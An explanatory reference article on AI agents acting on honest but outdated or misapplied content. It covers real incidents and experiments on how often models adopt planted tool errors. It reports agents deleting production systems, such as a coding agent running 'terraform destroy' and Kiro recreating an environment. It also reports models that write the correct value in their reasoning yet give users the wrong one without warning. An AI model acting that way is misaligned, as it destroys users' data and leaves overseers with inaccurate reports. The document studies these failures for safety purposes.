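# AI agents acting on honest but wrong third-party content

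## What does it mean for an agent to act on honest but wrong content?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to work towards a goal. If you ask about flights to Lisbon, a chatbot describes some, while an agent can search the fares, pick one and pay for it. To do this, the agent has to read third-party content, which is material that neither its developer nor its user wrote, such as web pages, manuals, records and the results that other programs return. Some of this content is wrong, often by accident. The writer may have mistyped a figure, had a different model of a machine in mind, or written the page years ago and never updated it. A person who reads such a page is misinformed, but an agent may also act on it and spend the user's money before anyone checks.

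### How the content gets in

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of agents that work from software documentation, divides an agent's loop into observing, reasoning and acting. A planner picks the next step based on the task and the results so far, and a tool user carries it out through a terminal or browser.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes how a model uses tools. A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to fetch a web page. The model writes a message addressed to the tool, the program runs, and its response, called the tool return, joins the end of the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again with that message in view, and this repeats until it hands control back. OpenAI adds that some calls change the world in ways that are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a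 file.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a simpler arrangement that fetches documents and places them in a model's input so that the model answers from them. Part of its appeal is that it can supply information from after the model's training ended, but the documents can also be out of date. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for outdated information, gives the example of a question about the current US president for which the search returns both current and outdated passages. A basic RAG system answers from what it has fetched, while an agent chooses its own queries, can search again, and may act on the result.

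*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that many applications put the developer's instructions and third-party data into a single context, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. The paper is about attacks, but an honest manual page enters the context in the same way.

### The maintenance guide

Suppose a company takes orders through a queue, a program that holds each order until another program processes it. The queue has slowed down, and an employee asks an agent to restart it by following the supplier's maintenance guide. The guide lists one command, `restart --clean`. An engineer wrote it for version 4 of the queue, where `--clean` deleted old log files. In version 5, which the company has used since last spring, `--clean` deletes every order still waiting. The guide has a date but no version number. The agent runs the command, and the queue works normally again,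 but the command has deleted four hundred orders.

Nobody lied. The engineer wrote a correct instruction, the supplier overlooked one page when it changed the option, the employee named a sensible source, and the agent did what the employee asked. The command did not even produce an error message. (An outage at Amazon, which the next section covers, is a rough real counterpart.)

### Five steps from error to harm

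The loss of the orders took five steps.

1. The source is wrong, at least for the case at hand. The guide describes version 4 and the company runs version 5.
2. The agent retrieves it. Had the search turned up the version 5 guide instead, the old page would have sat there harmlessly.
3. The agent believes it.
4. The agent acts on it, by running the command.
5. Nothing stops or reverses the action. No confirmation screen appeared, and nobody had a copy of the waiting orders.

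All five have to happen, so the chance of harm is the product of the chances that a retrieved page is wrong for the task, that the agent believes a wrong page, that it acts on what it believes, and that nothing catches the action. As a made-up example, suppose 5% of retrieved pages are wrong for the task, the agent believes nine in ten of those, it acts on half of what it believes, and safeguards catch four bad actions in five. Then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0045, or about one retrieval in 220, leads to harm. An agent that reads a hundred pages a day would take a harmful action roughly every other day. The share of wrong pages on the web, taken alone, is a poor guide to the harm, because an agent with good safeguards can read many wrong pages safely.

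Here, an agent "believes" a claim if its later steps treat the claim as true, which implies nothing about conviction. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) altered the tool returns of 14 models and examined the reasoning that some of them wrote out before answering. In some runs, the model questioned the return and even wrote down the correct value, but still gave the user the wrong one. The paper therefore measures the outcome instead, using the adoption rate, which is how often an agent repeats the wrong content in its final answer after that content appears in a tool return. This rate is a good measure of step 3 but a weaker guide to step 4, because an agent can repeat a wrong command to a user without running it.

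Agents differ most from chatbots in the gap between those two steps. When a chatbot repeats the stale command, the employee still has to type it, and an employee who knows about version 5 may stop. With an agent, the person who used to sift through the documents no longer sees the page. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes agents as a layer between the user and the search engine that sifts documents and takes actions based on them.

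### Kinds of honest error

An honest error is content that is false, outdated or wrongly applied, but not intended to mislead. The examples that follow are invented.

Stale content was correct when its author wrote it but no longer is. For example, an agent books a patient a taxi for Saturday because a clinic's website still lists Saturday hours that ended in June. Ouyang and colleagues similarly define outdated passages as ones that used to be relevant but have become obsolete.

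Other content was wrong from the start. A technician types 50 into a pump's data sheet when the gauge read 5.0, and an agent uses that figure to order a valve for the wrong pressure. Checking the sheet's date would not catch the error.

Content can also be correct, but for a different version or year than the task needs. For example, a tax office accurately publishes the 2024 allowance under a clear heading, and an agent uses it to fill in a 2026 return. The error is in using the page for that return, and whoever maintains the page has nothing to fix.

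Low-quality content comes from people who did not know the facts or did not check them. A forum user guesses that a capful of weedkiller per bucket is about right, and an agent copies the dose into a gardener's spraying schedule. The guess might be correct, but no evidence supports it.

An agent can do damage by taking a joke literally. Suppose someone posts on the staff intranet on 1 April that all meetings will now take place standing up in the car park. Every human reader understands that the post is a joke, but an agent changes the location on forty calendar invitations.

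Last, a machine can write the error and a person republish it. For example, a summarising tool garbles a railway timetable, a travel blogger posts the summary in good faith, and an agent plans a connection around a train that does not run. A machine-written mistake can also reach an agent as an ordinary tool result without anyone having published it. As Yang and colleagues point out, search tools may themselves compose answers from the pages they find, and an agent may have a second model read the pages and report back.

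These kinds overlap. The maintenance guide is stale if the supplier still presents it as current. If the supplier had filed it under "version 4" and the agent had used it anyway, it would be a correct page applied to the wrong version. Experiments also blur this line. In their most plausible web-search condition, Yang and colleagues replaced the right answer with a real value that either was once correct or is easy to confuse with the correct one, such as the name of the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz. The researchers planted these errors, so they are not a sample of the mistakes people actually make, but to the agent the doctored page looks much like an old one.

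### Three other hazards

Honest error is easy to confuse with three other problems, and the guide can keep them apart.

Suppose the agent runs `restart --flush`, an option the model made up. This is hallucination, because no source contains the false claim. If the guide instead includes a hidden line telling any AI system that reads it to email the customer list to an outside address, the attack is prompt injection, which places instructions in content so that a model reading it obeys the attacker. If a rival of the company gets into the supplier's website and edits the command so that it deletes orders, the attack is deliberate data poisoning, because the rival made the content false on purpose but added no instructions aimed at AI systems.

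An honest mistake on a web page can read exactly like a deliberate lie and do the user the same harm when an agent acts on it. Schlichtkrull uses the term "attack by content" for deliberate falsehoods that agents find and act on, and compares two advertisements to show how these differ from injection. The first offers airline tickets for £100 and tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is an order. The second offers the same tickets and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. That reads as plain information, and it is malicious only if the owner is lying. We can add a case in which the owner ended the refund scheme last month and forgot to change the page. The user loses the same £90, but there is no attacker. Schlichtkrull argues that one generally cannot tell true claims from false ones by their surface form, and that holds whatever the author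 intended.

Security researchers recognise the difference, at least in how they classify weaknesses. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists contaminated knowledge and outdated knowledge bases separately. As an example of outdated knowledge, it describes a medical system that relies on old information and misses newer research, which can mislead clinicians into worse treatment decisions.

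### Faithful and still false

Hallucination gets far more attention than honest error, and some of the usual checks for it miss honest error completely because they test faithfulness rather than factuality. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source provided, and factuality as agreement with knowledge about the world. An answer can meet either standard and fail the other, so one that accurately repeats a source's mistake can pass a faithfulness check.

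An agent that acts on honest but wrong content is faithful to its source but factually incorrect. The reverse case, an answer that is true but unfaithful, is better known. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A model that answers "water is odorless" is right, but it has hallucinated by the benchmark's definition. An agent acting on honest error would report the smell, as the passage requires, and be wrong. *HalluLens* (2025) allows for such errors. It judges hallucination against the user's input and the training data, and accepts that an output consistent with the training data can be factually incorrect without being hallucinated.

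*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes whether a claim agrees with the reference text from whether it is true. An answer contradicts the reference if the reference implies that a claim in the answer is false, and adds to the reference if the reference implies neither the claim nor its opposite. The paper compares the two standards on four kinds of answer, and they give different results only for a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. The reference is right in all four. The maintenance guide is a different case, because it implies a claim that is false. A checker that compared the agent's command with the guide would find a perfect match and pass the command.

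The standard advice is to tie a model closely to its documents. This reduces invention, which is one of the main reasons for using RAG, but it also makes the model reproduce the documents' errors more reliably.

### Obeyed or believed

An agent can obey third-party content as an instruction or believe it as evidence about the world. Most of AI companies' written rules concern obedience.

OpenAI's rules rest on a "chain of command", which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. The company's own rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Tool results come last and have "no authority by default", so the model must treat any instruction inside them as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, has the same rule for search results, documents and tool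 results. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that the email contains them but not simply carry them out.

The rule doesn't address whether the information is correct. Anthropic's guidance partly does, since it wants Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. A supplier's own maintenance guide would not ordinarily count as an unreliable website.

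Users also often delegate their authority to third-party content. OpenAI expects a coding assistant to act on the README file in a project, because anyone who asks for a new feature wants that. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) holds that when a user says "follow this recipe", the recipe's steps are authorised within the scope the user has set. By that reasoning, the employee authorised the restart command by telling the agent to follow the guide. But the command also implied that running it on this system would restart the queue without doing harm, and the employee's authorisation did not make that true.

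The same paper proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant part of untrusted content, and that adversarial material should not change it. This is a sensible defence against injection, which a later section covers. But an agent that met this requirement perfectly would still have deleted the orders, because the stale command was the task-relevant part.

OpenAI's closest example to the maintenance guide case appears in the October 2025 version of its document. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In the example, a user asks the assistant to follow new security procedures on an internal wiki page, which now includes directives to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The assistant should stop and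 ask, since these directives contradict normal security practice and an attacker may have changed the page. That is good behaviour, but it depends on the page looking wrong, and a line reading `restart --clean` looks normal in a maintenance guide under a heading about restarting.

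## What harm has come from it, and how often is the content wrong?

The closest public match to the maintenance guide comes from Amazon's shopping site. In a March 2026 statement about the causes of a run of outages, Amazon said one incident involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon does not suggest that anyone meant to mislead the engineer.

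### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon gives few details. Its retail technology team reviewed a few outages from a single week that the company describes as unrelated. In the one involving an AI tool, the engineer acted on the tool's advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon says it has since addressed the problem and updated its internal guidance, but doesn't say whether anyone corrected the wiki.

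A human engineer made the change here and did not catch the bad advice. The advice may have come without the wiki page's date, or the engineer may have seen the date and trusted the tool anyway; Amazon doesn't say. It says the tool "inferred" the advice, so the wiki may have contained the bad instruction, or the tool may have drawn a bad conclusion from an old page. We can't tell which without comparing the page with the tool's answer.

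The size of the loss is unknown too, because Amazon does not say which outage this was. One outage that month lasted nearly six hours and left shoppers unable to check out, see their account details or look up prices. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment". The wiki incident may have been the same outage or a much smaller one.

The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for Amazon's weekly retail technology meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon wrote a statement to rebut the press, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools in any way and that none involved AI-written code.

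These claims conflict less than they seem to. Amazon counted outages from one week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). A change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is also AI-assisted, even if it contains no AI-written code. Still, the Financial Times also reported, according to Roytburg, that someone deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting.

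The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about approvals. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and says the newspaper corrected some of its early assertions. Amazon does seem to have tightened some controls. Roytburg, citing CNBC, describes a plan for "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site, and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* covers a further measure.

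Amazon maintains that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" and calls it a user error. Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies cut their Amazon cloud bills, finds this unconvincing. According to Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, the tool read stale documents, the engineer followed its bad advice, and there were too few safeguards. Quinn's argument is stronger, because Amazon's own account includes all three factors, and calling the engineer's mistake the cause doesn't rule out the other two.

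An earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), should be left out of the count because the agent seems to have done the damage without relying on a wrong source. The Financial Times reports that in December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes to a system, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A cost calculator that customers use was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, and neither the company nor the newspaper mentions a document that misled the tool.

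### Orders for products that had gone

In another Amazon service, Buy For Me, software places the order. The service, which GeekWire says began rolling out in April 2025, lets shoppers buy from other companies' websites without leaving the Amazon app. Amazon duplicates the seller's listing, and when a shopper presses the button to buy, the service uses what Amazon calls "agentic AI capabilities" to send the shopper's payment and delivery details to the seller's site.

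Angie Chua, who runs a stationery brand in California, had avoided selling on Amazon for years. In late December 2025 she noticed odd orders from a Buy For Me email address, she told Modern Retail (*Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products*, 2026). Many were for products she had run out of or no longer sold. She cancelled and refunded several of them.

It is unclear whether the outdated information was on Chua's site or in Amazon's copy of it. Amazon says it takes descriptions, images and prices from merchants' own sites and refreshes them regularly. But Chua says she had fully removed some of these products from her shop, which suggests that Amazon was using an old copy. If so, the listing was correct when Amazon copied it and became outdated later. Any checks the service made before ordering did not block these orders, which Chua stopped by hand.

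Sammy Gorin, a New York artist who sells paper goods, keeps her wholesale prices in a password-protected part of her website, where shops must submit a resale or tax exemption certificate before they can buy. Gorin says she was still able to buy a product from that section through Buy For Me. The price was accurate for the retailers she had approved, but the service offered it to the general public, which is the same kind of error as using the 2024 tax allowance in a 2026 return. She worries that she could become liable for sales tax on orders that should never have been exempt, and that ordinary customers will see what her retailers pay. Modern Retail reports these as risks and doesn't report an actual tax bill.

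The system, rather than any source, probably caused one mistake described in the same report. One of Chua's vinyl stickers appeared on Amazon with a photograph of a pair of trousers, which she has never sold. Amazon says it may modify merchants' information for display but does not generate AI images of their products, and nobody seems to know where the picture came from. It apparently did not come from her shop, so updating her shop would not have helped.

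The losses here were small. Merchants spent time on cancellations and refunds, and some shoppers didn't get what they ordered. Fraud checks may have caught a few of the purchases. The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026) reports that users of Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, said its system flagged Amazon's automated orders as possibly fraudulent.

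### The wrong list of things to delete

In the best-documented case, the victim published a timeline. Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata, founded DataTalks.Club, whose students submit homework through an online course platform. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how an agent deleted that platform on the night of 26 February 2026.

He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers and databases. Terraform lists what it manages in a "state file", and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list.

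1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no list to read, Terraform treated the existing system as absent and began to build everything again.
2. He noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates.
3. While that was going on, he copied the old state file across and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones.
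4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. He thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead.

The older file listed the real course platform. The command deleted the servers, the network, the automatic backups and a database holding two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now pays about 10% more for his cloud services because he had to upgrade his support plan to get a quick answer.

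The agent's reasoning in the last step would have been fine if the list had contained only the duplicates, but it was disastrous for the list the agent was actually using. That list was accurate, since the platform it described did exist. The mistake was the agent's, because it used the list for the wrong job. The file also belonged to the user, so the case falls just outside this reference's definition of third-party content. It is still useful because an agent could make the same mistake with a supplier's inventory or a colleague's spreadsheet.

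Other accounts of the deletion give little sign that a record was involved. Fortune (2026) traces it to a setup mistake on a new laptop. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes it to overreliance and weak safeguards without mentioning the older file. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform commands and for never fully testing his backups. He had also overruled Claude's good advice to keep the two websites' systems separate, combining them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

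### A military record that nobody updated

On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities put the dead at 175 or more, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). This is a borderline case for this report because it is unclear what part AI played in the strike.

The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images described by Just Security show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that it had bright paint and playgrounds. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. Officers at US Central Command used that outdated data to draw up the strike coordinates, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch.

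Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, an AI program that combines data and supports decisions, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in this campaign. That does not show that Maven picked the school. Military Times reports that former military officials blamed "humans — not AI" and pointed to stale data that people had curated and fed into Maven. If they are right, better software using the same data could have made the same error.

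According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The targeting platform itself contained alerts about the age of the data, but nobody acted on them to stop the strike.

The underlying error was an ordinary one, a database entry that still showed a building's former use. How people used that entry determined the scale of the harm.

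### Why these cases do not give a rate

We can't tell from these cases how often agents in use encounter wrong content or act on it. We would also need to know how many times the same systems read something and nothing went wrong. Amazon reports that one of a few outages involved an AI tool, but not how many times its engineers took the tool's advice that week or how much of that advice was sound.

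The Buy For Me figures have the same gap. Amanda Stewart, who sells children's clothes, found about 4,000 of her products on Amazon and had received around 16 orders through the service since November. Modern Retail does not report that any of the 16 were for the wrong item. Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands, but the respondents were self-selected, and it asked about listings that appeared without consent, which can still be accurate.

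The publicly known cases are also unrepresentative. Grigorev's became known because he wrote about it. Amazon's became known because the company was defending itself against a newspaper story, and Quinn, who has followed AWS for years, cannot recall it ever demanding a correction over an ordinary outage. If the newspaper had not written about AI, the outdated wiki might well have stayed internal. Smaller errors, such as an agent booking a taxi for the wrong day, are even less likely to be reported.

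Even if we knew the rate of harm, we couldn't work out the rate of wrong content from it, because safeguards stop some of the bad actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one retrieval in 10,000 leads to a harmful action and, as before, that an agent believes nine in ten wrong pages and acts on half of what it believes. If 5% of retrieved pages are wrong, safeguards must miss only about one bad action in 225. If safeguards instead miss one in five, only about one page in 900 is wrong. Both cases produce the same number of incidents, but the serious problem is with the documents in the first and with the safeguards in the second.

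Measuring the content directly is more promising, provided that the audit keeps each page the agent read as well as the answer it gave. A checker can then compare the page with the facts and the answer with the page. Imagine an audit of 1,000 questions, each of which the agent answers from a single page:

| | Agent's answer is right | Agent's answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page is right | 910 | 50 |
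| Page is wrong | 10 | 30 |

These made-up numbers show why a single error rate misleads. The agent is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases (8%), and the page is wrong in 40 (4%). Correcting every page would remove at most 30 of the 80 wrong answers, because in the other 50 the model misread or misused a good page. An audit that marked only the answers would find the 8% error rate but not whether to fix the pages or the way the model uses them. It would also miss the ten cases in which the agent answered correctly despite a bad page. Because the example includes only answers, the audit would not measure errors in the agent's actions.

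How often an agent reads wrong content also depends on which pages it consults. If five of the 100 pages in a company's wiki are out of date, an audit would find an error rate of 5%. But if one of those five is the restart guide, and half of the agent's lookups go to that guide, then at least half of its lookups return outdated content. Experiments with planted errors, such as those of Yang and colleagues, cannot measure how often agents read wrong content in actual use.

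## Do agents notice when a source is wrong?

Agents sometimes notice that a source is wrong, but they rarely tell the user. When Yang and colleagues doctored the web search results given to 14 models, the models repeated a plausible wrong answer 68% of the time on average. Part of this is reasonable, because a web page is often right where a model's older memory is wrong.

### Planting the errors

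The 14 models come from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families, and many are the smaller or cheaper versions. Yang and colleagues gave each model three tools in separate tests and corrupted each tool's output.

The search test used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions whose answers change at different speeds. The agent wrote its own queries and could search repeatedly. Before the agent saw the search results, another model rewrote them to support one fixed wrong answer. It removed the right answer from the titles, text and web addresses but kept the domain names, so an altered page still seemed to come from its original site.

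The researchers separately tested three wrong answers to each question. The plausible one was an outdated or easily confused value, like the former chancellor in the earlier example. The unrelated one was the correct answer to some other question, so the search results might give "11" as the German chancellor. The invented one was a made-up name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an absurd number, such as the year 54543.

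In the second test, the agent had to summarise three papers or novels and could delegate the reading to a sub-agent, a second model that sent back a five-sentence report. The agent never saw the document itself. In one condition, the report got a main claim wrong, for instance by saying the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) uses convolution instead of attention. In the other, the report kept all its true claims and added a false one.

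The third test had 300 arithmetic problems and a code executor, which ran the agent's Python code. The code ran correctly, but the researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor of up to 2, or up to 101 in a harsher condition. They also reversed the sign in half the problems.

| Average over 14 models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
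| Adoption of a plausible answer, a replaced claim or a smaller numerical error | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Adoption of an unrelated answer, an added claim or a larger numerical error | 12.6% | 27.3% | 24.5% |
| Adoption of an invented answer | 36.9% | not tested | not tested |

Adoption rates varied widely by model and by tool. In search, adoption of plausible errors ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. A model that rejects most errors from one tool may still adopt most errors from another. Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, adopted only 4.9% of the smaller numerical errors from the code executor but 67.7% of the plausible errors from search.

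The models filter out some errors. They repeated about one in eight unrelated answers, compared with two in three plausible ones. They also repeated invented answers more often than unrelated ones, perhaps because a made-up politician still sounds like an answer to a question about politicians. In arithmetic, the models repeated 56.3% of the smaller errors that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those that reversed it. They repeated 13.0% of wrong sums and 57.1% of wrong logarithms. These results suggest that models catch errors that are obvious at a glance.

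Agents are likely to miss honest errors, because most such errors look plausible at a glance. An old phone number has the right number of digits, and last year's chancellor did hold the office. Of the search results here, the 68% figure is therefore the most relevant and the 12.6% figure the least.

### Answers the model already knew

High adoption doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong, since people give agents tools to supply what the models lack. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the override rate, which is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For the plausible and smaller errors, the override rate averaged 56.4% in search, 26.8% with the sub-agent and 33.5% with the code executor.

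All 14 models can correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading doctored results, several of them answered Albert II, a monkey that flew to space earlier but never went into orbit. The GPT models did 85% to 94% of the arithmetic correctly unaided, but they changed about half or more of those correct answers when the code executor returned a different result.

The researchers also ran a small check on four stronger models, using 90 of the search questions. Each model tried each question once without search and once with doctored search. The counts and the share of all questions in this table follow from the percentages they report.

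| Model | Questions on which the wrong answer reached the model | Adoption rate | Adopted answers as a share of all 90 questions | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 52.0% | 43% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 59.3% | 36% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 49.2% | 36% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 48.9% | 49% | 34.9% |

Stronger models do better than the average of the 14, but they still repeat the planted answer about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest adoption rate in the table, yet it ties for the fewest adopted answers overall because it never encountered the wrong answer on 36 of the questions. It may have answered some of those from memory, which the agents were allowed to do. The adoption rate excludes those 36 questions, so an agent's decision about whether to search can matter as much as its judgement afterwards. There are too few questions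 to rank the models from this table. The 95% interval for Sonnet's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

In one of Yang and colleagues' harder tasks, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts after reading a sub-agent's report with one decisive sentence changed. Adoption reached 94.7% and the override rate 91.9%. Some of the "known" answers that the report displaced were probably lucky guesses, so the override rate is less alarming than it looks. The models scored only 40.3% on these questions without the report, and with four options, random guessing would get at least two of three attempts right about 16% of the time.

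Errors also combine. In another test, six models had to find a literary fact, look up a number for it in a table, and use that number in a calculation. With correct tools, average accuracy was 98.8% when a sub-agent supplied the fact and 98.4% when search did. When both the fact and the calculation came back wrong, accuracy fell to 26.2% with the sub-agent and 19.8% with search.

Multiplying the rates at which agents avoided each error roughly accounts for the fall. In the search version, agents adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts and 52.7% of the wrong calculations. If the two errors were independent, an agent would avoid both in 0.374 × 0.473 = 17.7% of runs, close to the 19.8% that the researchers observed. An agent on a long task has to avoid adopting any of the wrong content it receives, so a moderate adoption rate at each step can still ruin most of the results.

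### Noticing without telling the user

In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted corrupted content warned the user about it. About two thirds of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer's searches, and without that model the figure is 1.5%.

To test whether models had failed to notice the errors they adopted, Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that six models produced just before giving an adopted answer. The clearest evidence comes from two Qwen models, whose reasoning is available in full. The larger one adopted a smaller numerical error from the code executor in 173 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of them and contained the correct value in 111, but only 12 of the final answers warned the user. The smaller Qwen model wrote the correct value in its reasoning in 259 of 355 such runs and never warned the user.

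In search, the same two models mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of the runs where they adopted the wrong content, but together they gave only one warning in 1,401 answers.

It is fair to say that the two Qwen models often notice a conflict, but we know much less about the other models. GPT-5.4 mini mentioned one in only 4.1% of its adopting code runs and 14.6% of its adopting search runs, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may omit a passing doubt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's much higher search figure, 62.8%, is based on 43 readable summaries from 519 adopting runs.

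The count of conflicts is also generous. It includes remarks about rounding and formatting, and human annotators who checked a sample of the Qwen search traces agreed with about 84% of the conflicts that the judging model had flagged. But the researchers looked only at runs in which the agent adopted the error, which leaves out those in which a model noticed the problem and rejected the tool's answer. These figures therefore don't measure how often models notice errors overall.

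Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned wrong output, which is another sign that models register errors in some way. Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three models, recorded just after the first result came back, using only runs in which the model went on to accept that result. The classifier separated wrong results from correct ones almost perfectly, so information about the error was present inside models that then passed the error on. The classifier may have relied on something superficial, such as an odd size or sign, so this doesn't show that the models recognized the error in any useful sense.

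The instructions may partly explain why a model would work out the right number and then report the wrong one. In the arithmetic test, the prompt told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, and a model might reasonably take that to mean it should give the tool's answer. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers as a statement from the user instead of through the tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The researchers point out that the two set-ups differed in more than the wording, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the instruction. The search test showed no such drop, with 75.4% adoption through the tool and 77.4% when the user pasted in the results. The search prompt said only that a search tool was available, so obedience is a weaker explanation there.

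Expressing doubt doesn't seem to protect agents either. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blindly Trust It* that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote more and hedged more in the first step of runs that later failed. Written doubts only help if they change the agent's next step or reach the user.

### Worse than no source at all

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an agent with a bad source does worse than the same agent with no source. They kept the prompt, the available actions and the eight-step limit the same, and changed only what the agent received when it searched a collection of Wikipedia-like pages. It received the relevant text, text from the wrong page, or no evidence.

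On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with faithful results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with misleading results. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same conditions. A better retrieval system raised Qwen's score with faithful results to 54.9 but barely changed its score with misleading results, which was 4.8.

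The "misleading" paragraphs were accurate text about the wrong thing, taken from other pages in the same question's set. They are a fair stand-in for a correct page applied to the wrong case, which is one kind of honest error, but a poor one for a mistyped figure or an outdated fact. In a milder version, the agent could reach only pages on neighbouring topics, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored just 9.5.

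The very low scores may reflect agents failing to answer rather than believing what they read. Zhang and colleagues also tested FEVER, where the agent only has to choose a label for a claim. Qwen2.5-7B was right 11.0% of the time with misleading results and 67.1% of the time without them. Random guessing would do better than 11%, so many of those runs probably ended without a usable label. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when given misleading results, which the researchers describe as floundering. These agents seem to have kept searching when they should have answered from memory. Outside the laboratory, that failure might cause a delay rather than a wrong action.

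*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests tool-using agents under noisy conditions. Yang and colleagues group it with other studies that put noisy or misleading feedback into agents' tools and mainly measure the loss in task performance. A drop in score alone can't show whether an agent believed a wrong source, because an agent that repeats a wrong figure and an agent that gives up both lose the point.

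One small test by Zhang and colleagues did involve false content. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a calculator for 100 school mathematics problems and altered the calculator's results, shifting whole numbers by about 10%. The model's accuracy was 83% with a working calculator, 52% with no calculator and 14% with the faulty one.

Agents recovered well when the bad evidence stopped. When only the first search returned bad text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 44.8 when every search returned good text. GPT-4o also did well after a single wrong result at the start, but its performance dropped sharply when every result was wrong. One outdated page among several good ones is therefore much less dangerous than a wrong claim that appears in every source the agent checks.

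These models, the August version of GPT-4o and members of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all date from 2024. The main result appears to hold for newer models too, based on a rough check using figures from Yang and colleagues. Grok 4.6 received the planted answer on all 90 questions and repeated it on 48.9% of them, so it was right on at most 51.1%, compared with 70.0% without search.

### How much of this is bad judgement?

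The experimenters knew that the page was wrong, but the agent had to decide without knowing. Suppose that a model's memory is right on 70% of some kind of question, that search results are right on 95%, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Only the search results are right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of cases, and only the memory is right in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%. When exactly one of them is right, the search results are the right one about 89% of the time. Always siding with the search results would therefore be a sensible policy, but an agent that followed it would score 100% for both adoption and override in an experiment where every result is wrong.

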